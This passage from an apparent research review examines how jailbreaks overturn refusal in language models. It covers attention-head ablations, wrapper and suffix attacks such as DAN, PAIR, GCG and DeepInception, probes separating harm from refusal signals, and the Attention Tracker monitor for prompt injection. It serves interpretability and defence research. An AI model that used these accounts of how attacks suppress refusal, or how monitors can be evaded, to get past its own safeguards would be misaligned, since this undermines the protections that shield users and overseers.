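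Kwon's experiments support part of the competition account. When Kwon blocked attention to the forced opening, refusal words in the safety-trained model gained 24% as much probability as the compliant continuation lost, compared with 3% in the base model. Safety training seems to add a small pull towards refusal, which competes with the model's ordinary tendency to continue the text. Neither study shows whether heads compete this way under suffix or wrapper attacks.

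### Why deleting a head may change nothing

If refusal depended on a few heads, deleting the right one should weaken it. Kwon deleted each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and none of the deletions lowered the refusal rate. Deleting all the attention heads in layer 12 also left the rate at 100%, even though the deletions changed the model's next-token predictions. Deleting the first attention layer stopped the refusals, but only because the model produced gibberish.

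Kwon repeated the layer test on Phi-3-medium, a model with 14 billion parameters and heavier safety training. Deleting attention had a sizeable effect only in the first layer, where it reduced refusal from 100% to 69% and made the replies less coherent. This test used just 16 requests. Kwon did not test MLP neurons, which might still contain a compact refusal mechanism.

Deleting a head is a weaker intervention than turning it against refusal, so these results can be consistent with Yin and colleagues' success with eight heads. Suppose ten heads each contribute 1 unit towards refusal, and the model refuses when the total is at least 5. Deleting any five heads leaves a total of 5, so the model still refuses. Reversing just three, so that each contributes −1, lowers the total to 4, and the model complies. Kwon's results are evidence against a few heads being necessary for refusal, but they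 don't show whether a few heads can overturn it.

Deletion tests can also understate a head's importance, because other components may compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this self-repair in Pythia-1B, a small model without safety training, on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads, particularly in later layers, other components made up for part of the lost effect, though never perfectly or consistently. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which shrinks the output of heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, lists self-repair as a limit on such ablations. Its tests on complete replies altered only 1% or 3% of heads, because changing many more can make the model's output collapse.

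Deleting larger groups of heads does weaken refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), Llama 3 began to give harmful answers after 50 heads were removed. For Llama 2, the study ranked heads by importance for each of 50 harmful prompts, and four heads ranked near the top every time. This is good evidence that some heads matter more than others. But needing to delete 50 heads suggests a good deal of redundancy, especially compared with the eight that Yin and colleagues pushed.

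The location of the important heads also differs between studies, even within Llama 2. Yin and colleagues found most of the suppressed heads in layers 0 to 3. The four consistently important heads were in layers 12 and 16, and the heads that stood out for Deng and colleagues were mostly in even later layers. Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. Yin and colleagues did not look beyond layer 14 and searched for heads that attacks change, while the 50-prompt study searched for heads whose removal weakens ordinary refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also found its most influential refusal heads in lower layers, but it looked for heads that attend to an empty reasoning section before the reply. Each study may have found a different part of the process, and none has shown that its heads are the main place where attacks act.

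### The effect of training on where refusal is computed

The heads found in Llama 2 may not have counterparts in other models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods: imitating example replies, imitating replies that include reasoning about whether the request is safe, and learning to prefer a good reply over a bad one. They then patched activations between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find the components with the largest effects on refusal.

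| Model | Example replies | Replies with reasoning | Preferences between replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head has the largest effect | One MLP dominates | Effects spread across MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects across components | MLPs dominate unevenly | Similar effects across components |
| Qwen3-8B | MLPs dominate | MLPs dominate | MLPs dominate |

The leading head in Llama worked against refusal under all three methods, but its normalised effect was weaker with reasoning (−0.20) and preferences (−0.15) than with example replies (−0.33). In Qwen after preference training, the strongest head had an effect of 0.19, compared with 0.48 for one late MLP. Yin and colleagues left MLPs out of their analysis, so their method would miss most of what affects refusal in a model like this.

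*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that both attention heads and late MLPs contribute to refusal, and that the pattern is more distributed in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. But its MLP evidence is strongest for refusals that come from a lack of knowledge, so it is less relevant to refusals of harmful requests.

The component rankings are less reliable for Gemma than for Qwen. When Nguyen, Dras and Naseem resampled their prompts, the rankings for Gemma correlated at only 0.45 after training on example replies and 0.39 after preference training, while those for Qwen correlated at between 0.79 and 0.90. We would expect Gemma's instability if many components have similar effects, because small changes in the data can then reorder them. Even with the same settings, one Gemma model switched between refusing and complying on 7% of harmless prompts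 from one run to the next.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem propose that training on example replies left Llama and Gemma especially vulnerable to role-play and similar wrappers because it concentrated refusal in a few heads. If so, models with more distributed refusal should resist attacks better. The Llama results fit this explanation, since the model's vulnerability fell as the leading head's influence shrank. The Gemma results fit less well, because its components had similar effects after training on example replies, yet it was still vulnerable. Preference training produced a similar spread in Gemma but much stronger resistance, so the spread of refusal across components can't be the only thing that determines whether an attack can overturn it.

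## Whether redirected attention predicts which attacks succeed

If attacks succeed by drawing attention away from the harmful request, more attention should move when the model complies than when it refuses. Most attention studies can't test this prediction, because they covered only successful attacks or compared stronger attacks with weaker ones. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, by Gautam, Shah and colleagues, compares complying and refusing runs in three appendix experiments on wrapper attacks.

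### The same shift whether the model complies or refuses

Gautam and colleagues first tested the idea that a request's tokens attend too much to the wrapper around it, which pushes the model towards compliance. They call this wrapper leakage. They put 200 harmful requests into four jailbreak wrappers and two harmless ones, and ran them on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept only the requests that each model refused without a wrapper, which left 198 for Qwen, 130 for Llama and 32 for Mistral. A judge model decided whether each reply complied.

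The main measure was the attention from the request's tokens to the wrapper, divided by the attention among the request's tokens. Harmful wrappers raised this ratio, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Three other measures also did not reliably separate the two outcomes: how evenly heads spread their attention, how much went to the first token, and how much stayed on nearby tokens. The wrappers changed the queries, keys and values a great deal, but by nearly the same amount in complying and refusing runs.

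This is good evidence against the simple form of wrapper leakage, but weaker evidence against redirected attention in general. The usual claim is about heads at the template tokens, whereas Gautam and colleagues measured attention from the request's tokens. The heads at the template tokens could attend less to the request without changing this ratio. A suffix attack couldn't change the ratio at all, because the causal mask stops the request's tokens from attending to a suffix that comes after them.

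Redirected attention could cause attacks to succeed even if attention at the template tokens shifts equally in successful and failed attacks. Suppose a wrapper halves a head's attention to every request, from 0.8 to 0.4, and the model refuses if the head contributes at least 1 unit towards refusal. For a request with a refusal content of 3.0, the contribution falls from 2.4 to 1.2, and the model still refuses. For a request with a refusal content of 2.0, it falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the model complies. Redirection caused the model to comply with the second request, even though attention shifted equally for both. The size of the shift would predict which wrappers work well, but not which requests a particular wrapper works on. A better test would keep the request the same and vary the attack.

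### One hundred replies to the same prompt

In the second experiment, Gautam and colleagues sampled 100 replies from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B to the same request in the same wrapper, with enough randomness that each model sometimes complied and sometimes refused. They recorded internal states at the first, third, fifth and tenth tokens of each reply and trained linear probes to predict whether the reply would comply.

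The probes worked well for Llama and Gemma, especially on the residual stream and MLP outputs. The signal was clearest in Llama's late layers and Gemma's early to middle layers. The probes did much worse for Mistral, though its replies were too unevenly split between compliance and refusal for a fair test.

Because all 100 runs use the same prompt, differences between requests or wrappers can't explain why some replies complied and others refused. But for the same reason, the experiment can't test the effect of redirected attention before the reply. The model computes the same states and attention weights over the prompt in every run, so the template tokens attend to the request by the same amount each time. Even if a wrapper raised the chance of compliance from zero to 50% by redirecting attention, the experiment would find no difference at the template tokens between the replies that complied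 and those that refused.

The runs first differ when the model samples different tokens, and the recorded states come after that point. A probe may be detecting that one reply began with "Sorry" and another with "Sure". Gemma's early-layer signal would fit this explanation, because states in early layers still largely reflect the token at their position. To rule it out, researchers could train a second classifier on the text of the reply so far and check whether the internal states improve on its predictions. They would also need to test the probes on new replies, because with only 100 examples and thousands of numbers in each state, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels.

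*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) shows that a model's sampled reasoning can almost entirely determine whether it refuses. In one experiment, the prompts' harmfulness scores varied widely between replies, with a standard deviation of at least 0.43, but hardly varied once the written reasoning was fixed, with an average of at most 0.03. The researchers chose the prompts for this property, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

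Gautam and colleagues also used entropy to measure how evenly attention was spread over the wrapper, the request and other tokens. A head that gives 70% of its attention to the request and 20% to the wrapper has the same entropy as one that does the reverse, so this measure could miss a shift in attention from one to the other.

Probes applied to the prompt before the reply starts avoid the problem of sampled text. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes on the last prompt token, using 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods. The probes predicted whether an attack would succeed with more than 80% accuracy in three models and at least 70% in two others. Accuracy was much lower on attack methods left out of training, typically averaging under 70% and often falling below chance.

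Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks rely on different features. The probes may instead have learned, in part, to recognise the attack method. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so knowing the method would help predict the outcome. In either case, the states before the reply contain information about success, but we can't tell from them whether redirected attention produced it.

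### Small adjustments and deleted heads

The third experiment tested whether changing particular heads could make an attack fail. Gautam and colleagues first tried mild interventions, either adding a bias to the attention scores or multiplying a head's output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2. These had weak and inconsistent effects, even on heads whose deletion did matter. Deleting the top-ranked heads reduced compliance with held-out jailbreak prompts much more, and left replies to harmless prompts close to normal. Looking for large changes in the size of a head's output was the simplest way to find these heads, and it worked best.

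Biasing attention had only a weak effect, which is some evidence against redirection, but only if the bias was large enough to undo the attack. Raising a head's attention to the request from 0.2 back to 0.8 requires adding about 2.8 to the request's attention scores. Adding 1 would raise it only to 0.4.

The effect of deleting heads is harder to explain by diversion alone. A refusal head that no longer attends to the request contributes little, so deleting it should not bring refusal back. The deleted heads must have been helping the attack, perhaps by writing output that suppresses refusal or by carrying the wrapper's instructions forward. This is more consistent with the continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found than with safety heads that have merely stopped attending to the request.

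Gautam and colleagues interpret the three experiments together as evidence of a distributed mechanism in the model's representations. The third experiment is only limited evidence that the mechanism is distributed, because deleting a selected group of heads would also work if a few heads were responsible for most of the effect.

### Averages can hide a few important heads

The comparison by Gautam and colleagues may not rule out the attention view, because it used broad statistics for whole layers and only a few heads may matter. Yin and colleagues made Llama-3-8B comply by pushing only eight of the 416 heads they examined. If eight heads each gave the request 0.4 less of their attention and the rest didn't change, the average over all 416 would fall by less than 0.01. Ordinary differences between prompts could easily hide a change that small.

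This reply has reasonable support. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and doing the same to matched groups of random heads did not reproduce the effect. But replacing the output of one MLP also cut harmful compliance, by 33.3 percentage points, so attention heads are not the only components that matter.

The reply also needs evidence that the important heads behave differently when attacks fail. Yin and colleagues can't provide this because they kept only successful attacks. For an attack that rewrites requests in the past tense, *ASGuard* (2025) traced the connections that most affected the model's output and found heads that were active only when the attack succeeded. It then made separate lists of heads for suffix attacks and for attacks that restate requests in logical form. A defence that adjusted the listed heads worked better than one that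 adjusted random heads. Some heads therefore behave differently when attacks succeed, but the method does not show whether the difference is in where those heads attend or in what they write.

Attention averaged over every layer and head can still differ between successful and failed jailbreaks. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 successful and 58 failed attempts on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. In the successes, harmful words in the prompt tended to receive a smaller share of attention, and harmful words in the model's own reasoning tended to receive a larger share. In one pair of examples, harmful words in the prompt received 2.7% of attention in the success and 4.3% in the failure, while those in the reasoning received 6.8% and 0.7%.

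This appears to contradict Gautam and colleagues, but Lin and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the final answer. By then the model had already begun to comply or refuse, which may have caused the difference in attention. A model writing a harmful answer would be expected to attend to a plan in its reasoning, and a model that is refusing may have no such plan. The successful and failed attacks also used different prompts. An attack that describes the request in milder words gives the model fewer harmful words to attend to, which lowers their share of attention even if no attention head behaves differently.

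The studies measure attention at different points and compare different things:

| Study | Attention measured from | What the study compares | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | Request tokens | Complying and refusing runs | No reliable difference |
| Lin and colleagues | Answer tokens | Successful and failed attempts | Less attention to harmful prompt words in successes |
| Hu and colleagues | Last prompt token | Stronger and weaker versions of an attack | Less attention to the request under stronger versions |
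| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Last template token | Suffixes that work on many or few requests | Greater dominance by suffixes that work on many |

None of them compares attention weights at the template tokens, head by head, between a success and a failure on the same request.

### Wrappers may work differently from suffixes

The negative result might also apply only to wrappers, which, unlike suffixes, can change the request's own states. Some evidence suggests that redirection is associated with success for suffixes. In the attacks that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied, successful suffixes strongly dominated the attention output, while failed ones varied widely and some also dominated. We would expect this pattern if a suffix must dominate to succeed but also needs something else, such as a request that the model refuses only weakly.

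Dominance also reflects the content the suffix writes, so this result is not about attention weights alone. However, Eddoubi and colleagues did find that successful suffixes and successful prefixes differed in attention weights.

Chowdhury and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for wrappers, because they separated wrapped requests that the model still refused from those it no longer refused. At the template tokens that open the reply, the difference between harmful and harmless requests kept 0.26 to 0.30 of its usual strength when the model still refused, about twice as much as when it did not. So successful and failed attacks do differ at the template tokens, where Gautam and colleagues did not measure attention. Some of the groups are very small, and for Llama, two of the four wrappers left only four and five refusals to compare. Chowdhury and colleagues also measured internal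 states, so their results can't show whether attention caused the difference.

Wrappers and suffixes may therefore work differently, but no study has measured both in the same way. In the same paper, Gautam and colleagues reduced wrapper jailbreaks in several models by training the models to keep their attention weights the same with and without a wrapper, so attention probably matters for at least some wrappers.

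### A large share of attention may have little effect

A third reply is that attention weights measure influence poorly. Models often attend heavily to a few tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these "attention sinks" often have very small value vectors, so they add little to a head's output.

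*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compared how much attention sinks receive with how much they contribute to the output in models that process images. In one group of models, sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's size, and removing them hardly changed the output's direction. In some layers of Gemma 4, however, sinks had values of ordinary size and supplied most of the output.

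Two wrappers might take equal attention from the request, but only one might write something that opposes refusal. Gautam and colleagues measured the size of changes in the values, but not their direction. Two changes of the same size could push the model in opposite directions.

This reply is correct about attention weights, but it doesn't support the view that redirection alone explains success. If complying and refusing runs have the same attention weights and differ in what the heads write, then written content determines the outcome. The averaging reply supports the attention view better because it implies a difference in attention that researchers could find by examining the right heads.

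### A test with matched successes and failures

To look for that difference, researchers could collect pairs of attacks on the same request, one that usually succeeds and one that usually fails. Paired suffixes would have the same number of tokens. Some of the pairs Ben-Tov and colleagues used for patching might be suitable. Paired wrappers would be slightly different wordings of the same wrapper, equal in length, with the request in the same place.

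Because refusal is partly random, the researchers should sample perhaps 20 replies to each prompt. They could then keep pairs in which one attack succeeds at least 80% of the time and the other at most 20%. They would take all measurements from the template tokens, before the model samples any of its reply.

The change in each head's contribution to refusal between the failed and the successful attack splits into the weight, content and product terms introduced earlier. The two prompts have the same length, so there is no separate term for added tokens. The researchers would add up the terms separately for the request, the template tokens and the attack text. In suffix pairs, the content term for the request must be exactly zero, which provides a check on the calculation. For the attack text, only the total is easy to interpret, because the tokens differ between the two prompts.

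Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so about 51 would pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance. The researchers should therefore select heads using half of the requests and test them on the other half. They could then compare how well the weight terms and the content terms predict success, including on attack methods not used to select the heads.

Finally, they could copy the selected heads' attention weights from the successful run into the failed one. If redirection at those heads causes success, the attack that failed should now work, and copying the weights of other harm-sensitive heads should have much less effect. If no head's attention differed between successful and failed attacks of either kind, the attention view would be much harder to defend than it is against evidence from layer averages. A difference for suffixes but not for wrappers would suggest that the two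 kinds of attack need separate explanations.

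## Whether the model still registers harm when an attack succeeds

A model that complies with a harmful request may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered the harm and still not refused. A probe for harm can still flag the request if the attack only prevents refusal, but will miss it if the attack also makes the model's internal representation of the request look harmless.

Registering harm and refusing are hard to tell apart in ordinary data, because safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Researchers therefore look for exceptions, such as harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

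### Two positions in the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied such exceptions in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token. The model can use the whole request at both positions, so the activations at either could encode a judgement of it. At each position, they checked whether the activations for the exceptions were closer to those for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

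At the last instruction token, requests grouped by harm. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the other harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless ones. At the last template token, requests grouped by whether the model refused. Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built on this result, scores a prompt by

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\left[\cos(x_\ell,\mu_\ell^{+})-\cos(x_\ell,\mu_\ell^{-})\right],$$

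where $x_\ell$ is the state at the last instruction token after layer $\ell$ of $L$, and $\mu_\ell^{+}$ and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ are the average states for harmful and harmless requests. A positive score means the prompt lies closer to the harmful ones.

The difference between the two averages also gives a harm direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, yet adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion" task. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

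This shows that the directions do different things, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word that a push towards refusal would make more likely. In Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the refusal direction also produces "No" for a request to make a bomb, where the correct answer is "Certainly". One of the researchers agreed, in the comments on their forum post about the paper, that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting refusal words.

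The tested jailbreaks used adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. These generally moved the model's representation at the last template token away from refusal, but some left the harm signal at the last instruction token strong. Persuasion seems to leave it strong, since Latent Guard still classed as harmful 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2. Retraining models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harm signal.

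### Comparing models that disagree

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the distinction between the two positions on 15 open models. They used requests that one model refused and another answered. For models $A$ and $B$, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that $A$'s harm score is higher for a request that $A$ refused than for one that it answered, counting only requests on which the two models disagreed. They then calculated

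$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1 .$$

The result is zero if both models' scores reflect only the request, because any advantage for $A$ is then an equal disadvantage for $B$. It is positive if each model's score follows its own decisions. Latent Guard's score gave a median of 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token, while the models' probability of opening with a refusal word gave 0.45. The harm signal at the end of the instruction is therefore largely independent of the decision to refuse.

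However, Mishra and colleagues found a problem with the original clustering experiment. To label requests at the last instruction token as accepted or refused, Zhao and colleagues had removed the template tokens, which made models refuse less. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models, it mostly made the replies incoherent. In Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share the model actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%. Many of the original exceptions may therefore not have been cases of compliance.

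### Harm features that feed refusal features

If harm and refusal are separate, we still need to explain how one leads to the other. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) investigated this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Like Kumar and Ahuja, they worked with features, the directions that sparse autoencoders find.

For each of seven categories of harmful request, they selected the features in each layer that were closest to the refusal direction, then kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the opening of the reply. They classed features that appeared in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some categories as harm features. This division is rough because a feature that responded to every kind of harm would count as a refusal feature.

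To test the link between the two groups, the researchers multiplied the activity of the harm features by −3. Refusal features at the template tokens then fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. They fell by only 5% and 19% when the researchers did the same to sets of random features 100 times as large. The probability that the reply began with "I", the usual start of a refusal, also fell much more when they changed the harm features than when they changed random ones. So refusal seems to depend partly on harm features earlier in the computation.

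The researchers then compared adversarially reworded requests with versions that stated the harm openly. They included only pairs in which the model refused the open version.

| Fall in activity | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal features, successful attacks | 73% | 40% |
| Harm features, successful attacks | 49% | 10% |
| Refusal features, failed attacks | 18% | 10% |
| Harm features, failed attacks | 30% | 5% |

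Successful attacks on Llama sharply reduced the activity of refusal features but preserved most of the activity of harm features. In Gemma, both fell, though most of the loss in harm features came from the template tokens. Failed attacks on Gemma also reduced harm-feature activity by 30%, so a moderate loss is not enough to make an attack succeed.

Yeo and colleagues also tested suffixes that presented the request as fiction or satire, which reduced refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In a Gemma example, once the suffix had suppressed the refusal features, suppressing the harm features made little further difference. The suffix may have interrupted the link between harm and refusal, since the causal mask prevents it from changing harm features at the request's tokens. The small effect could also be because there was less refusal activity left to reduce.

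### Attacks that weaken the harm signal

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery reached a different conclusion in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026, first released in 2024). They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts, and focused on four models that were easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They found a harm direction by comparing harmful questions with harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording, using the last instruction token in a middle layer.

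Successful jailbreaks reduced the similarity between the model's state and this direction in most models. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and smallest in MPT 7B. But the size of the reduction did not predict which attacks worked best. Asking for a poem caused one of the largest reductions, yet succeeded only about 30% of the time on Qwen. A role-play attack called "evil confidant" caused a smaller reduction and succeeded 96% of the time.

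Ball and colleagues also tested whether the reduction matters. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change it made to the model's internal state, then subtracted this average while the model processed other jailbreaks that had succeeded. They repeated the test after removing the part of the average along the harm direction.

| Model | Success after subtracting the full change | Success after subtracting the change without its harm part | Success after subtracting a random vector |
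|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | less than 1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

Much of the repair depended on the harm part in the first three models, but almost none of it did in MPT. Even in the first three, the remaining part worked better than a random vector, so Ball and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks do more than suppress the model's representation of harm.

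However, Ball and colleagues' harm direction may not measure harm alone. They validated it by showing that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, but adding the refusal direction does this too. Knowing that states at the end of the instruction might reflect refusal, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the prompt's tokens. The reductions were smaller in every model except MPT. This could be because the original direction partly captured refusal, or because averaging weakened the harm signal.

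### The harm signal during the reply

An attack may also change the signal after the model starts to answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakScope*, studied seven attacks over the full replies of Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. They trained probes at the last prompt token to separate harmful from safe prompts. In Llama 2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from around layer 10.

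In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classed most jailbreaks as safe. DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon, which wrap the request in fiction or in coding and writing tasks, still looked safe to the probes in the final layers of Llama 2 7B. By those layers, AutoDAN, which generates wrappers automatically, and PAIR, which uses another model to reword the request, looked harmful.

He and colleagues describe this as a change in perceived harm, but their probes may have read refusal instead. When they translated two of the three kinds of probe direction into words, one end gave "Sure" and "certain", and the other gave "cannot" and "Sorry". The probes also read the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found that states follow the model's decision.

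The researchers then used such words to find the attention heads that contributed most to refusing or agreeing. In Llama 2 7B, they identified one refusal head in layer 21 and one affirmation head in layer 26. In the table, a value of 1 means the refusal head is as active as it usually is on harmful prompts, or the affirmation head is as active as it usually is on safe ones.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
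|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GCG suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |

GPTFuzz, which mutates wrappers automatically, mainly weakened the refusal head, while GCG and PAIR mainly strengthened the affirmation head. This contradicts He and colleagues' summary that all the attacks suppress refusal heads. Across the five models, the correlation between activity in these heads and the probe results ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because He and colleagues chose the heads using words taken from the probe directions.

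Token-by-token measurements of the reply showed that an attack can also succeed after the model starts to refuse. In one AutoDAN example, Llama 2 7B's refusal head was active as the model began to refuse, but the activity faded and the model then helped. A single measurement before the reply would miss this change. With DeepInception, the signals looked like those for a safe prompt throughout.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harm and refusal separately in Llama 3.1 8B, before and during the reply. In layer 27, they found three patterns among successful attacks:

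- DAN, a role-play wrapper, left the harm signal strong but suppressed refusal.
- PAIR suppressed the harm signal but left refusal active.
- CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code, suppressed both.

During the reply, the harm signal became strong for DAN and PAIR, and moderate for CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising harmful content as it writes it. But they found the direction used here by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it may reflect the subject of the text rather than a judgement that the text is harmful. They also measured the signal at its peak token for each attack, which makes recovery look stronger than an average would.

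### Why the studies disagree

The studies use similar words for different measurements:

| Study | Where it measures harm | Source of the harm signal | Effect of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Last instruction token | Harmful and harmless instructions | Stays strong for some attacks |
| Yeo and colleagues | Features across the prompt | Features specific to some categories of harm | Falls slightly in Llama, by half in Gemma |
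| Ball and colleagues | Last instruction token, middle layer | Harmful questions and close harmless rewrites | Falls in most models |
| He and colleagues | Last prompt token, all layers | Harmful and safe prompts | Falls early, then depends on the attack |
| Chua and colleagues | Last instruction token, layer 27 | Harmful requests and ordinary chat prompts | Depends on the attack |

Attack type accounts for part of the disagreement. Chua and colleagues used the same model, layer and directions for three attacks and found different patterns. The model also matters, since Yeo and colleagues found a gap between Gemma and Llama.

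Token position probably explains more. Mishra and colleagues found that the same score was largely independent of the model's decisions at the last instruction token but followed them at the last template token. Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play results are consistent with this, since the harm signal weakened mainly at the template tokens. Token position may also resolve an apparent conflict over PAIR. He and colleagues found that PAIR prompts looked harmful in late layers, while Chua and colleagues found that PAIR suppressed the harm signal and left refusal active. The two results agree if He and colleagues' probes detected refusal rather than harm. In that case, PAIR may succeed because the model starts to refuse and later complies.

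In a suffix attack, the last instruction token (the last token of the user's message) is part of the suffix instead of the request. The attack can therefore change the harm signal there, even though it has no effect on the request's own tokens.

Layer choice affects how easily harm and refusal can be separated. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. Ball and colleagues measured harm in the middle layers, where their direction could more easily have included refusal. The comparison prompts also matter, because harmful requests differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, and a direction based on that contrast may include those differences. The close rewrites that Ball and colleagues used control for this better.

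Whether a probe still detects harm after a successful attack also depends on where researchers set its threshold. With a threshold based on ordinary harmless prompts, one of Mishra and colleagues' probes flagged 79% of the harmful jailbreak-style prompts that models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of harmless prompts with alarming words or jailbreak-style wrappers, while the models refused only about 5% of such prompts. Much of the apparent harm signal could therefore have been a response to unusual wording.

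### Information the model holds and information it uses

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's decision. He and colleagues note that the accuracy of their own probes shows only that harmful and safe prompts are separable. Mishra and colleagues found that classifiers given only the text of a prompt detected harm about as well as probes at the last instruction token. Most of what those probes detect may therefore be available from the wording alone.

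Yeo and colleagues trained one probe on the full residual stream and another on the refusal features alone, using plain harmful and harmless requests. They then tested both on successful adversarial requests. In Llama, the full probe classed 97% of these as harmful, while the refusal-feature probe classed 66% as harmless, in line with the model's behaviour. Llama may still have represented the harm in a form that no longer led to refusal. But the test included no harmless requests with the same adversarial wording, and a probe trained on random features classed 99% of the successful attacks as harmful. The full probe may therefore have classed almost any unfamiliar request as harmful.

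Interventions give better evidence about whether the model uses the harm signal. Suppressing harm features weakened refusal features, and adding the harm direction changed the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. These results show that the model can use the signal, at least when researchers change it strongly, but not whether the signal that remains during a successful jailbreak still influences the reply.

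Researchers could test whether the remaining harm signal still affects refusal by removing it from the request's tokens during a successful attack. If the probability of refusal fell further, the model would still have been using the signal, but too weakly to refuse. If the probability didn't change, the attack might have stopped the signal from affecting refusal, or the probe might have been reading information that the model never used for refusal. Removing the same signal from the plain request would distinguish these two explanations, because refusal should weaken there only if the model normally relies on the signal.

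## Defences that monitor or correct attention

If attacks succeed by drawing attention away from the harmful request, defenders could watch for the shift, reverse it while the model runs, or train the model to resist it. Such a defence needs a way to tell which tokens the model should attend to. This is hard with jailbreaks because the request and the attack text usually arrive in one message with no marker between them. It is easier with prompt injection, a related attack for which researchers developed a monitor called Attention Tracker.

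### Monitoring attention to the instruction

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that a model processes for someone else, such as an email that a user wants summarised. The application can distinguish the user's instruction tokens from the data tokens, so a monitor can measure the attention to each. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that a few heads normally attend to the instruction but shift to the injected text during an attack.

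To find these heads, they gave a model a simple instruction with 30 random sentences as data, then added a standard injection to each sentence and ran the model again. For each head, they added up the attention that the last prompt token gives to the instruction. They kept the head if

$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - 4\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of this attention. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads pass the test, or roughly three of 1,024. For a new prompt, the monitor averages the attention that the selected heads $H$ give to the instruction:

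$$\mathrm{FS} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\;\sum_{i \in \text{instruction}} A_i^{(h)} .$$

If this focus score falls below a threshold, the application rejects the data.

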